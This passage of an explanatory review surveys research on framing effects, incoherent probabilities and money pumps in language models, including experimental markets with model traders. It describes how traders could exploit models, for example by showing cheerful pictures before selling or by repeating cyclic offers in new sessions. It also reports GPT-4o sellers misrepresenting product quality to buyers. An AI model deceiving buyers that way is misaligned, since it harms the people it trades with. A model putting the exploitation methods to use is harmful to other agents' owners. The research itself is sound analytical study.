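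Lim and colleagues scored bias from −100 to 100 and compared the scores for positive and negative questions. On stories about disability, the difference was 35 points for Qwen2.5 3B, 34 for the 7B model and 4 for the 14B. In the Gemma 3 family, the difference rose from 6 points at 4B to 27 at 12B. Models with 30 to 72 billion parameters were more accurate and less biased, but differences between the two kinds of question remained.

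Overall, increasing model size reduces framing effects more clearly on questions with right answers than on choices and advice. We would expect this if training mainly removes the inconsistencies it penalizes. But the evidence on choices comes mostly from models that differ in more than size, which could hide an effect of size.

### Knowing the odds and choosing otherwise

Placing something irrelevant beside the options can also change a model's choices, even when the description of the options stays the same. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) tested this on eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. In each round, the model chose between a bond that paid $3 and a stock that either paid $10 or lost $10. A good stock paid out 75 per cent of the time and a bad one 25 per cent. The model didn't know whether the stock was good or bad, but it saw the stock's result after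 each of six rounds and then estimated the probability that it was good.

A stock that pays out with probability q earns 20q − 10 dollars on average, because it wins $10 with probability q and loses $10 otherwise. If the stock is good with probability p, then q is 0.25 + 0.5p, and the average comes to 10p − 5 dollars. This exceeds the bond's $3 only when p is above 0.8. After k wins in n rounds, the correct value of p is 1/(1 + 3^(n − 2k)). If there is one more win than losses, p is 0.75, which is too low to justify buying the stock. A second extra win raises p to 0.9, which is high enough.

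Before each choice, the model saw a picture, such as a successful marriage proposal or a losing sports team, and described the memories the picture brought to mind. The instructions said the picture was unrelated to the investment, but Zheng estimates that moving from the most negative pictures to the most positive raised the share of stock choices by 16.8 percentage points. The models' probability estimates barely changed and stayed close to the correct values.

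The models also bought the stock far more often than would maximise their average earnings, given their own estimates. A fixed taste for risk could explain the extra purchases, but not why the same estimate led to different choices after different pictures. Telling the models to use only their stated probability did not eliminate the mismatch between their estimates and their choices.

According to Zheng, the picture leads the model to write down cheerful or gloomy recollections, which then influence its choice. Of two descriptions of the same picture, the more cheerful one made a stock purchase more likely. After Zheng controlled for the tone of the recollections, the picture had no statistically significant effect. The estimates may have been steadier partly because they came later in each round, after the stock's result. When Zheng asked for the estimate immediately after the picture,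 the picture had a small effect on it too.

A trader could use this by showing a cheerful picture before selling the model a stock and a gloomy one before buying it back at a lower price. Someone who checked only the model's stated probabilities would miss the problem. The GPT-5 models were less affected by the pictures and had a smaller gap between their estimates and their choices.

### Misled by the wording, or informed by it?

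A model that changes its answer may have made a mistake, or it may have treated the wording as information. "200 people will be saved" can mean "at least 200", which makes the sure programme more attractive. Someone who asks about the chance of failure may be more worried about failing than someone who asks about the chance of success, and a good adviser might take that into account. *CogBias* (2026) cites earlier findings that models trained to follow instructions sometimes showed larger framing effects. This is some indirect support for the second explanation, since we might expect larger effects if such training makes models look for hints about what the user wants.

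This explanation is plausible for the disease problem and for some of the changes in advice. It cannot explain the arithmetic errors, where the amounts determine the correct answer, or the effect of pictures that the model recognized as irrelevant.

Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies in a smaller test with three models. Without either remedy, the wording changed the advice 34.2 per cent of the time. Telling the models to work out both probabilities and rely on those reduced this to 22.8 per cent. If the models had been responding only to hints about the user's wishes, that instruction should have removed nearly all of the effect. Stating both probabilities in the prompt reduced the rate to 6.7 per cent, about as often as the advice changed when the researchers repeated the same prompt. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from models failing to translate one description into the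 other, although stating both probabilities also removes any hint that the choice of wording gave.

The distinction matters less for an agent that trades, because a trader's wording is no evidence of what the agent's owner wants, even though a user's wording may be evidence of what the user wants. An agent that takes hints from the latest message can give considerate advice and still lose its owner's money. It would be safer if it restated every offer in a standard form before deciding. Lim and colleagues tested a similar procedure, in which the model rewrites the question with the opposite wording, drafts a guideline that covers both versions and then revises its answer. On the stories with missing information, this reduced the difference in answers between positive and negative questions by 92 per cent on average, but it required four calls to the model instead of one.

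## Can a bettor make a certain profit from the probabilities that models state?

Restating every offer in a standard form protects a model only if the probabilities it uses to judge the offers are consistent. The forecaster in the earlier example, who gave rain a 60 per cent chance and no rain a 50 per cent chance, would lose 10 cents on a pair of $1 tickets whatever the weather. Language models make the same kind of mistake, and researchers can measure its size without waiting for the outcomes.

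### De Finetti's theorem

Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a bettor can make a Dutch book against a set of stated probabilities exactly when no probability distribution fits all of them. To check this, we list every case the events can distinguish and give each case a share of the total probability, so that no share is negative and the shares add up to 1. The stated probabilities fit if we can choose shares so that each event's probability equals the sum of the shares of the cases in which it happens. The rain forecaster's probabilities don't fit because there are only two cases and their shares would have to add up to 1.1.

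The theorem covers every possible combination of bets. As Andrews points out, a model that passes the test on a set of answers will therefore pass any other coherence test on the same answers.

We can also measure how badly a forecaster fails. Suppose it gives event i the probability pᵢ, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in case j and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor stakes bᵢ on event i, where a negative stake is a bet against the event. The largest profit the bettor can guarantee is

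L = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The inner minimum is the bettor's profit in the worst case. Without the limit on total stakes, the bettor could double the profit by doubling every bet. This optimisation problem is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly if the list of cases is not too long.

Andrews and Sarkar show that L is also the size of the smallest correction that would make the probabilities consistent, where size means the largest change to any one probability. For the rain forecaster, L is 0.05. The bettor sells the forecaster half of each ticket for a total of 55 cents and pays out 50 cents. Changing the forecasts to 55 and 45 per cent, a move of 5 points each, would remove the profit.

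In an example from their own data, a model estimated where a stock's next daily return would fall, measured in units of the stock's recent standard deviation:

| Event | Stated probability | What the bettor does | Bettor's cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return from −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | Buys a third of a $1 ticket | −13.33 cents |
| Return from 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | Buys a third of a $1 ticket | −12.78 cents |
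| Return from −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | Sells a third of a $1 ticket | +27.22 cents |

If the return falls between −1 and 1, exactly one of the bettor's two tickets pays, and the payment covers what the bettor owes on the third. Otherwise no ticket pays. Either way, the bettor keeps about 1.11 cents per dollar staked. The model's answers would be consistent if the first two probabilities each rose by 0.0111 and the third fell by the same amount.

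### Fifteen models, fourteen questions

In the main experiment, Andrews and Sarkar gave each model a stock's previous 60 daily returns without the company's name. The model then estimated the chance that the next day's return would fall in one of four ranges, or in some combination of them. Four ranges give 14 events, excluding the empty combination and the one that covers every return. The researchers asked about each event in a separate session, for two stocks on each of 50 dates in late 2025.

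The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. A bettor's guaranteed profit against it averaged about 0.2 cents per dollar staked (0.002067). The profit was at least 0.1 cents in 48 of the 100 cases and at least 1 cent in 6. Rounding could account for at most 0.005 cents. The least coherent model was Mistral Small 3.2, with an average profit of about 20 cents per dollar (0.1994). Making its 14 answers consistent would require moving at least one of them by 20 percentage points on average.

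More coherent models also tended to forecast better. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The correlation between the models' rankings on coherence and accuracy was 0.91. However, the accuracy scores covered a narrow range, from 0.1966 to 0.2157, while the profits differed by a factor of almost 100. Some of the models may have seen the actual returns in training. A model that remembered them would be both accurate and coherent, so memory could explain part of the correlation.

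These results give little support to the idea that newer and more capable models are always more coherent. GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, did better than much newer models such as Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The providers' default reasoning settings may explain part of this. GPT-OSS-120B reasons by default before answering, while Mistral Small 3.2 has no reasoning mode. A model that counts how many past returns fell in each range can reach matching answers in separate sessions, because the count is the same each time. To separate this effect from that of model size, we would need to run the same model at several reasoning settings.

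Stock returns may also be an unusually easy subject, since a model can start every answer from past frequencies. A model asked about an election or a new product has nothing similar to count, so its answers could be much less consistent.

### Accuracy and size in other tests

An earlier measure of guaranteed profit comes from Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They treat the model's probabilities as the opening prices of an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and adjusts it as people trade. A bettor who moves the price of an event from F to p earns log p − log F if the event happens, and log(1 − p) − log(1 − F) if it doesn't. If the model gives an event probability F and its opposite probability G, the largest guaranteed profit is

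V = −2 log( √(F(1 − G)) + √((1 − F)G) ).

This measure is more sensitive than L when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. If one forecaster states 0.50 for an event and 0.60 for its opposite, and another states 0.89 and 0.01, both totals miss 1 by 0.10. L is therefore 0.05 for each, but V is about 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. The higher figure seems reasonable, because a forecaster that gives an event a probability of 0.89 should give its opposite 0.11, not 0.01.

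Paleka and colleagues applied ten checks to forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1. One check required the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, to equal the chance of both. Another required the chances of an event and its opposite to add up to 1. On that check, the reasoning model o1-mini gave answers at least as inconsistent as 0.50 and 0.60 in 58 per cent of cases for questions from forecasting websites, and in 52 per cent for questions based on news articles.

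As in the stock experiment, more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score was 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. Error rates on the MMLU exam predicted forecasting accuracy slightly less well, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. But the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score varied widely between consistency checks. It was 0.92 for the conditional check on website questions and −0.36 for the check on events and their opposites on news questions, where more accurate forecasters tended to be less consistent.

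The same researchers tried to repair GPT-4o mini's forecasts by asking it related questions and adjusting its answers until no profit remained. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used in the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks, and they were not reliably more accurate. A bettor could therefore exploit a kind of inconsistency that the repair had missed.

None of these results isolates size. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, compared three sizes of Qwen2.5 on statements about subjects such as capital cities, mountain heights and fictional objects. The models judged each statement in a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format. A bettor can profit within one format, for example by betting on a statement and its opposite, or across the two by buying a ticket at the lower price and selling it at the higher one:

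| Model | Median profit within a format | Average profit across formats | Statements with cross-format profit above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.024 | 0.151 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.000 | 0.021 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 13.3% |

The profit across formats is half the difference between the two probabilities, because the bettor splits the stake between two tickets. A profit above 0.25 means the model's two answers differ by more than 50 percentage points. The 7B model gave answers this far apart about three times as often as the 3B model.

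The model did worst on mountain heights and river lengths. Bettors who used negated or reworded versions of these statements made median profits of 0.43 and 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5, which requires a flat contradiction. The median profit on capitals was zero. The model seems to contradict itself mainly where it doesn't know the answer.

Dragonevskiy found that the 3B and 7B models gave nearly every statement a probability close to 0 or 1. Such confident answers can be consistent with each other even when they are wrong, so overconfidence may partly explain the low profits within a format and the apparent improvement with size.

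Dragonevskiy also gives a theoretical reason why size might not help. Suppose half the writers of a model's training text assert a claim and half deny it, and those who assert it wrote 60 per cent of the formal text and 40 per cent of the casual text. A perfect predictor of this text would give the claim a probability of 60 per cent after a formal question and 40 per cent after a casual one. A bettor could buy a ticket for 40 cents in casual language, sell it for 60 cents in formal language, and keep 20 cents whether or not the claim is true.

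Adding parameters would not remove this profit, because the prediction is already perfect. Goldstein's Dutch book depended on a model outputting its most probable answer, but this Dutch book works even if the bettor trades at the model's exact probabilities. The argument applies only to training on next-token prediction. But Dragonevskiy reports that further training with a penalty for guaranteed profit sharply reduced that profit.

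### One question at a time or all together

The way researchers ask for probabilities can matter as much as the choice of model. Andrews and Sarkar tried several changes with GPT-OSS-120B:

| Change to the prompt | Effect on guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| State how often past returns fell in each range | Falls |
| Tell the model to count those returns itself | Rises sharply |
| Name the company | Rises slightly |
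| Name the company and add a news headline | Rises sharply |
| Ask about an event and its opposite together | Falls |
| Ask about two less closely related events together | Rises |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Falls almost to zero |

Giving the model the frequencies and telling it to count them had opposite effects. This may be because the model recounts in each session and makes different mistakes, whereas frequencies in the prompt are the same every time.

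Irrelevant remarks also raised the profit, in some cases about tenfold. The researchers added one of seven notes from the person asking, such as a comment about having had coffee. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and from one in which the person guessed 70 per cent but admitted knowing little about forecasting. The guess could create a Dutch book if it pulls every answer toward 70 per cent, because the probabilities of an event and its opposite would then add up to more than 1. Even a note that the person's phone battery was at 70 per cent made the answers less coherent.

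Questions that link several events are harder to answer consistently. When the researchers added 16 questions about two stocks together, such as the chance that both would fall sharply, the average profit rose by 0.00244. But adding questions can never lower L, so they also compared sets of eight events. In the linked sets, the joint events covered every way one event could happen, so their probabilities had to add up to that event's probability. The profit in these sets was 0.00097 higher than in less closely linked ones for two stocks, and 0.0021 higher for two days.

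Random variation explains little of the incoherence. Averaging five answers to each question lowered the profit only modestly, because the models gave the same answer all five times to 95 per cent of the questions. A bettor who found a profitable combination could therefore expect to find it again in new sessions.

The near-zero profit when the model saw all 14 events suggests that it can apply the rules of probability but does not account for related events when it sees only one event. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar difference on questions about politics, technology and entertainment. They tested whether equivalent questions received equal probabilities, whether the probabilities of a complete set of outcomes added up to 1, and whether any event received a higher probability than another event it implied.

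Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5 32B were each given ten scenarios for each rule. When each question was asked in a separate conversation, violation rates were above 50 per cent for almost every combination of model and rule. When all the questions were asked in one conversation, Gemini violated the rules in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma in one. These rates show how often a Dutch book existed, but not how much it would earn.

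This fits Goldstein's prediction that probabilities will fail to add up across separate conversations but may add up within one. It also means that a test with every question in one prompt will miss most of the opportunities open to a bettor, who can ask each question separately.

### When probabilities change over time

An agent's probabilities can be consistent on each day and still allow a Dutch book, if the probability it expects to hold tomorrow differs from the one it holds today. Suppose an agent gives a new shop a 60 per cent chance of surviving the year. A sales report will arrive tomorrow, and the agent thinks it equally likely to be good or bad. It would raise its estimate to 70 per cent after a good report and lower it to 30 per cent after a bad one, so its expected estimate for tomorrow is 50 per cent.

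Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, describe how a bettor can exploit the gap. The agent buys a $1 ticket that pays if the shop survives, and also sells the bettor a contract that pays whatever the ticket is worth tomorrow:

| Day | What the agent does | Cash if the report is good | Cash if the report is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Buys the ticket at today's price | −60 cents | −60 cents |
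| Today | Sells the contract at the ticket's expected price tomorrow | +50 cents | +50 cents |
| Tomorrow | Pays what it owes on the contract | −70 cents | −30 cents |
| Tomorrow | Sells the ticket back at its new price | +70 cents | +30 cents |
| Total | | −10 cents | −10 cents |

The agent no longer holds the ticket, so it has lost 10 cents whether or not the shop survives. It considered the price of each trade fair at the time.

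Let D be the largest gap, over all the events, between the agent's probability today and its expected probability tomorrow. If the agent must always be able to cover the contracts it has sold, the bettor can take at most D/(1 + D) of the agent's starting wealth in this way. Here D is 0.1, so the limit is about 9 per cent.

An agent can close the gap by updating with Bayes' theorem, which means that its new probability of A after learning E is its old probability of A and E together, divided by its old probability of E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes an older set of bets, devised by the philosopher David Lewis, against agents that update in other ways. These bets guarantee a profit only if the agent has committed in advance to how it will update. This is a strong assumption about a person, but it is more plausible for a language model, because a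 bettor can show the model both versions of tomorrow's report in test sessions today and see how it responds. This works only if the developer does not replace the model overnight.

Forgetting can create the same gap without a mistake in reasoning. In an example by William Talbott, someone is almost certain that she ate spaghetti last night. She expects that in a year she will put the chance at only 10 per cent, because she will have forgotten and eats spaghetti about one night in ten. Similarly, a company whose model sessions share an account could lose money if one session trades on a report that another never sees.

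Reason and colleagues found that a generally more accurate model can be less coherent over time, though they tested statistical models rather than language models. TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data, was the most accurate model on seven of eight datasets. But on every dataset that involved sorting items into categories, it was far less coherent over time than a simpler and generally less accurate method.

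*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem? (2025)* found that larger and more capable pre-trained models update their beliefs more consistently with Bayes' theorem. But *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play? (2026)* found that a model's updates can start out approximately correct and get worse over a long interaction. This could matter for a trading agent, which may see hundreds of prices and messages in one session.

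Filbry and colleagues provide better evidence about reasoning, because they compared the same models with reasoning on and off. In a game of Twenty Questions, they compared the probabilities a model gave for different animals with those obtained by applying Bayes' theorem to the model's own judgements about each answer. Without reasoning, all five models drifted from these values after a few questions. Reasoning reduced the error in all three models that supported it, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

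In another task, the models had to identify a fictional protein from experimental results, using probabilities given in the prompt. Reasoning brought their answers close to the exact solution when a formula existed. When no formula existed, models recognised that they needed a simulation but sometimes made up its results. Gemini 2.5 Pro got close to the correct probabilities once it could run Python code.

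### From stated probabilities to bets

A Dutch book against a model's stated probabilities leads to a loss only if the model will buy or sell bets at prices that match them, and it may not. In Zheng's investment experiment, models gave nearly correct probabilities but bought the stock more often than those probabilities justified. A model's trades may therefore be more or less exploitable than its forecasts.

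An agent can also refuse to bet, or buy only below its stated probability and sell only above it. Dragonevskiy restates a theorem by the statistician Peter Walley, which implies that these prices are safe from a Dutch book exactly when some coherent set of probabilities lies between the buying and selling prices. Since L is the smallest correction that makes the probabilities coherent, a margin of L on each side is always enough. On the 14 stock events, GPT-OSS-120B would need an average margin of about 0.2 cents on a $1 ticket. Mistral Small 3.2 would need about 20 cents, which would rule out most trades. But to set this margin, the agent would have to know which events the bettor might combine, and a careless remark in the prompt could make the margin too small.

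An agent that is willing to accept each bet on its own is not always committed to accepting them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has 4 dollars and needs 2 for the bus. He might accept either of two 2-dollar bets but refuse to make both, because if he lost both he would have to walk home. This objection matters less when the stakes are small compared with the agent's wealth.

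Incoherent probabilities can also be reasonable. Someone who knows that a mathematical claim is either provable or refutable, but not which, might sensibly give it a probability of 50 per cent, even though a bettor who has found the proof could then make a certain profit. Most of the failures described above are harder to excuse, because noticing them takes only simple arithmetic.

A Dutch book also doesn't show how an agent ranks outcomes, since a model can have coherent probabilities and cyclic preferences, or the reverse. Coherence doesn't make a forecast useful either. Andrews and Sarkar note that someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent is coherent.

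Who profits also depends on which side of the bets the agent takes, since the same incoherent odds guarantee it a profit if it takes the other side of every bet. The risk of loss is greatest for an agent that must quote prices and let its opponents decide whether to buy or sell, as a model would if a company used it to run a betting market.

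## Do inconsistent answers cost agents money when they trade?

An agent whose answers form a cycle loses nothing until a trader exploits them. The trader has to find the cycle, make offers in the right order and charge a fee that the agent will pay. The agent must also fail to notice that it keeps returning to the same options.

### What the trader needs

The trader does not need better information than the agent. Rabinowicz describes the exploiter as a clever bookie who knows no more than the agent does.

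Finding a cycle is easier with a language model than with a person, because anyone with access to the model can question it beforehand. If one triple in a thousand contains a cycle, a trader who checks triples at random will need about 3,000 questions, three for each of about 1,000 triples, to find one. He must also be able to supply the items. Many cycles among the 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used would be worthless to him because they include outcomes nobody can sell, such as an asteroid strike.

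The order of the offers matters because an agent will trade around a cycle in only one direction. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A will swap A for C but not A for B. The agent's answers show both the cycle and its direction.

The fee is a further obstacle. As *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* points out, the agent must prefer A to keeping both B and the fee. If the agent refuses, the trader can lower the fee or charge a dollar with some small probability. The essay argues that he can't keep reducing the fee or the probability forever, because there may be no arbitrarily small payment and no physical way to produce an arbitrarily small probability. In practice, the trader's own costs will probably stop him sooner, since a fee that doesn't cover the cost of making the offer brings him no profit.

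Finally, the agent may notice that it is trading in a circle. GPT-4 chose to remove every cycle that Lucassen and colleagues showed it, but a trader would not point the cycle out. If the trader takes $3 per circuit, and the agent has an even chance of noticing and stopping after each one, he can expect to take 3 + 1.50 + 0.75 + … = $6 in all. If he makes each offer in a new conversation, the agent cannot see its earlier trades.

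These conditions rarely seem to occur together in people. In *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, a writer who had thought about the question on and off for months could not find one example of somebody leading a person through a cycle of trades for profit, even though human preferences do form cycles.

### What different agents would lose

Suppose a trader makes an agent three offers per round. Each time, he offers to swap the item the agent holds for the next one in the loop from A to C to B to A, for a $1 fee. If the agent refuses, the trader repeats the offer. The three items have the same market price, so he doesn't mind which ones he is left with.

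An agent with a stable cycle accepts every offer and pays $3 per round. An agent with no cycle that considers the items about equally good and picks at random, ignoring the fee, accepts half the offers and pays $1.50 per round on average. This loss is not certain, because the agent has a one in eight chance of refusing all three offers in a round. But over ten rounds the trader makes $15 on average, and his chance of getting nothing is about one in a billion. If the agent instead uses the fee to break the tie, it refuses every offer and loses nothing.

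An agent may also give the fee some weight without always obeying it. Under the rule that turns a model's scores into choices, suppose the items have equal scores, each dollar is worth k points and the temperature is 1. The agent then accepts a fee of f dollars with probability 1/(1 + e^(kf)), so the trader's expected takings per offer are

f / (1 + e^(kf)).

With a higher fee, the trader earns more per swap, but the agent is less likely to accept. The trader earns the most when kf is about 1.28, where the agent accepts 22 per cent of offers and the trader earns about 0.28/k dollars per offer on average. If the agent cares twice as much about money, the trader can earn only half as much.

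| Agent | Accepts a $1 swap | Takings per round at $1 | Takings per round at the best fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable cycle, with each swap worth $5 to it | Always | $3.00 | Just under $15 |
| Near-equal options, ignores the fee | 50% | $1.50 | No limit until its money runs out |
| Equal options, a dollar is worth 1 point | 27% | $0.81 | $0.84 |
| Equal options, a dollar is worth 5 points | 0.7% | $0.02 | $0.17 |
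| Equal options, the fee breaks ties | Never | $0 | $0 |

The agent that ignores the fee can lose more than the agent with cyclic preferences, because the cyclic agent won't pay more for a swap than the swap is worth to it. Considering the fee can therefore protect an agent as well as a consistent ranking does, provided the options are close in value to that agent.

An agent with preferential gaps may behave like the one that ignores the fee, as long as the fees are too small to give it a preference between the options. It does better if it never accepts anything worse than what it has already turned down. Starting with A and $10, it might accept C and $9, then B and $8. It would then have to refuse both A and $7 and C and $7, because it has already turned down A and $10 and C and $9. The trader gets at most $2, and the agent has not lost anything by its own standards.

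Most of the preference-cycle studies described earlier did not attach a fee to the choice, so a 50–50 split between two items doesn't show which of the table's last four rows a model belongs to. To find out, a researcher would have to add a dollar to one of the items and measure how far the split moves.

### From stated preferences to actual trades

According to Andrews's summary, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) observe that language models can lose money through Dutch books if their probabilities are incoherent, and through money pumps if their preferences are intransitive. Andrews and Sarkar list this work among those that propose fixes for such weaknesses.

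A pump built from a model's answers makes money only if the model trades as it answered. No later experiment appears to have run a money pump on a language model agent that remembers its earlier trades, so nobody knows how often such an agent would notice the pattern, or whether more capable agents would notice it sooner.

The mismatch between choices and prices would be a good subject for such an experiment, because a trader can guess its direction without testing each pair of gambles. In *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, the disagreements mostly ran the way the title describes:

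| | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |

More reasoning made both kinds of disagreement rarer, but the direction of the remaining disagreements was just as predictable. At either reasoning setting, the usual pattern was more than four times as common as its opposite. Anthropic's model improved the most and OpenAI's the least.

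Suppose an agent would choose the safer gamble over the riskier one, but prices the safer one at $7 and the riskier one at $9. It starts with the riskier gamble:

| Offer | Agent gives | Agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Swap the gambles | Riskier gamble | Safer gamble |
| 2. Sell at its own price | Safer gamble | $7 |
| 3. Buy at its own price | $9 | Riskier gamble |

The agent ends up with its original gamble and $2 less. However, the experiment collected only selling prices, and an agent that would sell a gamble for $9 might not pay $9 to buy it. The last offer might still work on models with the reversed endowment effect that Tak and colleagues found.

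A correction for inconsistent prices has to cover all the models that trade with the same money. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) studies agents built from several models, each corrected so that nobody can make a Dutch book against it alone. The combined agent can still be open to one. Suppose one model puts the chance of an interest rate cut at 60 per cent and the chance of no cut at 40 per cent, while another puts each at 50 per cent. Both models are coherent, but if the agent uses the first to price bets on a cut and the second to price bets on no cut, it will pay a total of $1.10 for a pair of bets that is certain to return $1.

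The paper also gives an upper limit on the bettor's profit. If the agent quotes prices on m contracts, and those prices lie a distance ε from the nearest coherent set, the profit by the paper's measure is at most √m × ε with stakes of one unit. Here m is 2 and ε is about 0.071, so the limit is 10 cents, which is exactly what the bettor can make.

### Putting a price on inconsistent shopping

Economists can estimate what a money pump would earn without running one. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) introduced the money pump index, the amount a trader could extract from a consumer whose purchases are inconsistent with each other. Economists usually express it as a share of the consumer's spending.

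The shopper from the budget test, who spends $12 a week and buys more of whichever food is more expensive, illustrates how the index works. Suppose the test's two sets of prices alternate from week to week and the food keeps. Each week, a trader pays $9 for the basket the shopper will want the next week, then sells it to the shopper that next week for the $12 it would cost in the shops. He makes $6 every two weeks, or 25 per cent of the $24 the shopper spends. If the shopper bought more of whichever food was cheaper, the trader would instead pay $12 for each basket and sell it for $9.

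For a cycle of purchases in which basket xₖ was bought at prices pₖ, and each basket was chosen when the next one was affordable, the index is

Σ pₖ·(xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σ pₖ·xₖ,

where the last basket is followed by the first. The top line adds up how much cheaper the next basket would have been each time. The bottom line is total spending.

Echenique and colleagues applied the index to household food purchases. They found many violations, but the index was small for most of them, and they could not reject the hypothesis that the consumers were rational. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) uses similar data, covering 494 households, 375 goods and 26 weeks. No utility function could explain the purchases of 396 of the households, but most of the contradictions involved only two or three purchases.

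Four households in five were inconsistent, but a trader would have earned little from most of the inconsistencies. Cycle rates in language models likewise don't measure how much money a trader could make. A model with few cycles could lose more money than a model with many, if its few cycles involve expensive items and strong preferences.

The money pump index has advantages over the Critical Cost Efficiency Index, which Chen and colleagues used on GPT-3.5. Andrews notes that a shopper whose choices contradict each other can still score a perfect 1 on the efficiency index, whereas the money pump index is positive whenever there is a contradiction. But the money pump index can jump when purchases change only slightly, which makes it awkward to use as a penalty in training.

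A shopper with several contradictions has a pump value for each, and researchers usually report the average or median. A trader would care more about the total. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) proposes an index of the total, but its trader also exploits violations of a condition stricter than having a utility function. The index can therefore be positive even when a utility function explains all of a shopper's purchases, so a high score would not always indicate a preference cycle.

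### Model traders in experimental markets

Markets give better evidence than questionnaires about whether agents lose money, because the agents actually trade. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) used a market in which human traders tend to produce price bubbles. Each trader starts with 4 shares and 100 units of cash. In each of 30 periods, a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, while cash earns 5 per cent interest. At the end, each share is worth 14.

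A share is also worth 14 throughout, because 14 units of cash would earn 0.7 in interest, the same as the average dividend. We can therefore see how badly traders misprice it. The researchers ran three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the same model in each market. They then ran three mixed markets with four copies of every model:

| Model | Typical distance of price from 14, single-model markets | Average final wealth, mixed markets | Compared with not trading |
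|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 680.4 | +1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 671.4 | −7.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | 688.5 | +9.7 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | 689.6 | +10.8 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | 668.5 | −10.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | 674.4 | −4.4 |

The distance is the square root of the average squared gap between the price and 14. It was about 21 for the average price in human markets. The last column follows from trades only moving wealth between agents, so an agent that never traded would have finished with roughly the average of all the agents, 678.8.

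GPT-4o is a later model than GPT-3.5 from the same company. When each model traded with copies of itself, GPT-4o kept prices much closer to the true value. In the mixed markets, however, it finished slightly behind GPT-3.5, and both did a little worse than if they had not traded. With only three markets, differences this small could be due to chance. Grok-2 had the largest average loss, which was only 1.5 per cent of what it would have had without trading.

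Models that priced better did not take money from the others, perhaps because they had few chances to. Prices stayed near the true value in two of the three mixed markets. The researchers also told the agents to maximise their own profit rather than to search for each other's inconsistencies, and no agent knew which models it was facing. An agent that trades safely in such a market might still lose money to a trader who had studied that agent.

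Newer models differ from one another too. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash priced assets much as economic theory predicts, while Qwen3 14B produced a bubble in 56 of 58 runs. Changing how much memory the agents had made little difference, so remembering earlier prices is evidently not enough to prevent a bubble. It may not prevent a money pump either, since an agent also has to recognise a pattern in what it remembers.

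*LiveMACE* (2026) compares trading accounts that ran the same model with and without a lasting memory, under the same market conditions:

| Model | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $10,178 | $9,993 |
| Grok 4.20 | $10,107 | $9,885 |
| Qwen3-Max | +0.33% | +6.83% |

Grok held back from a Bitcoin trade after retrieving two rules it had written earlier. Qwen3-Max kept 11 notes but earned much less than the account without notes. These are selected cases, so they show how memory can help or hurt a trader but not how often. Neither case involves an exploiter. An agent whose notes make it reluctant to trade would probably be harder to pump, but it would also miss good trades.

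### Losses with other causes

An agent with consistent preferences can still lose money if it believes something false, so a trading loss is not by itself evidence of inconsistent preferences. Someone who pays 20 for a share worth 14 may have miscalculated, or may have hoped to resell it for 25.

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built an online marketplace in which GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. Sellers knew the quality of their products, but buyers saw only the advertised quality, the price and the seller's ratings. Sellers misrepresented quality when ratings were the only safeguard, but did so less when they could attach a warrant, a deposit they forfeited if a buyer successfully challenged their claim about quality.

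Suppose a good product is worth $12 to a buyer, a poor one is worth $4, and anything advertised as good sells for $10. A buyer who believes the advertisement expects to gain $2 but loses $6 if the product is poor. The loss comes from the false belief, and no ranking of the products would have prevented it. If the seller has put down an $8 deposit that the buyer can win through a $1 challenge, the buyer can recover $7 and finish $1 ahead. Losing the deposit wipes out the $8 the seller would have made on a poor product that cost $2, so the seller would have done better to sell a good product that cost $6 and earn $4.

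The experiment used one model throughout, so it can't show whether more capable buyers are harder to deceive. The model, a capable one, was also both buyer and seller, and greater capability could help the seller as much as the buyer.

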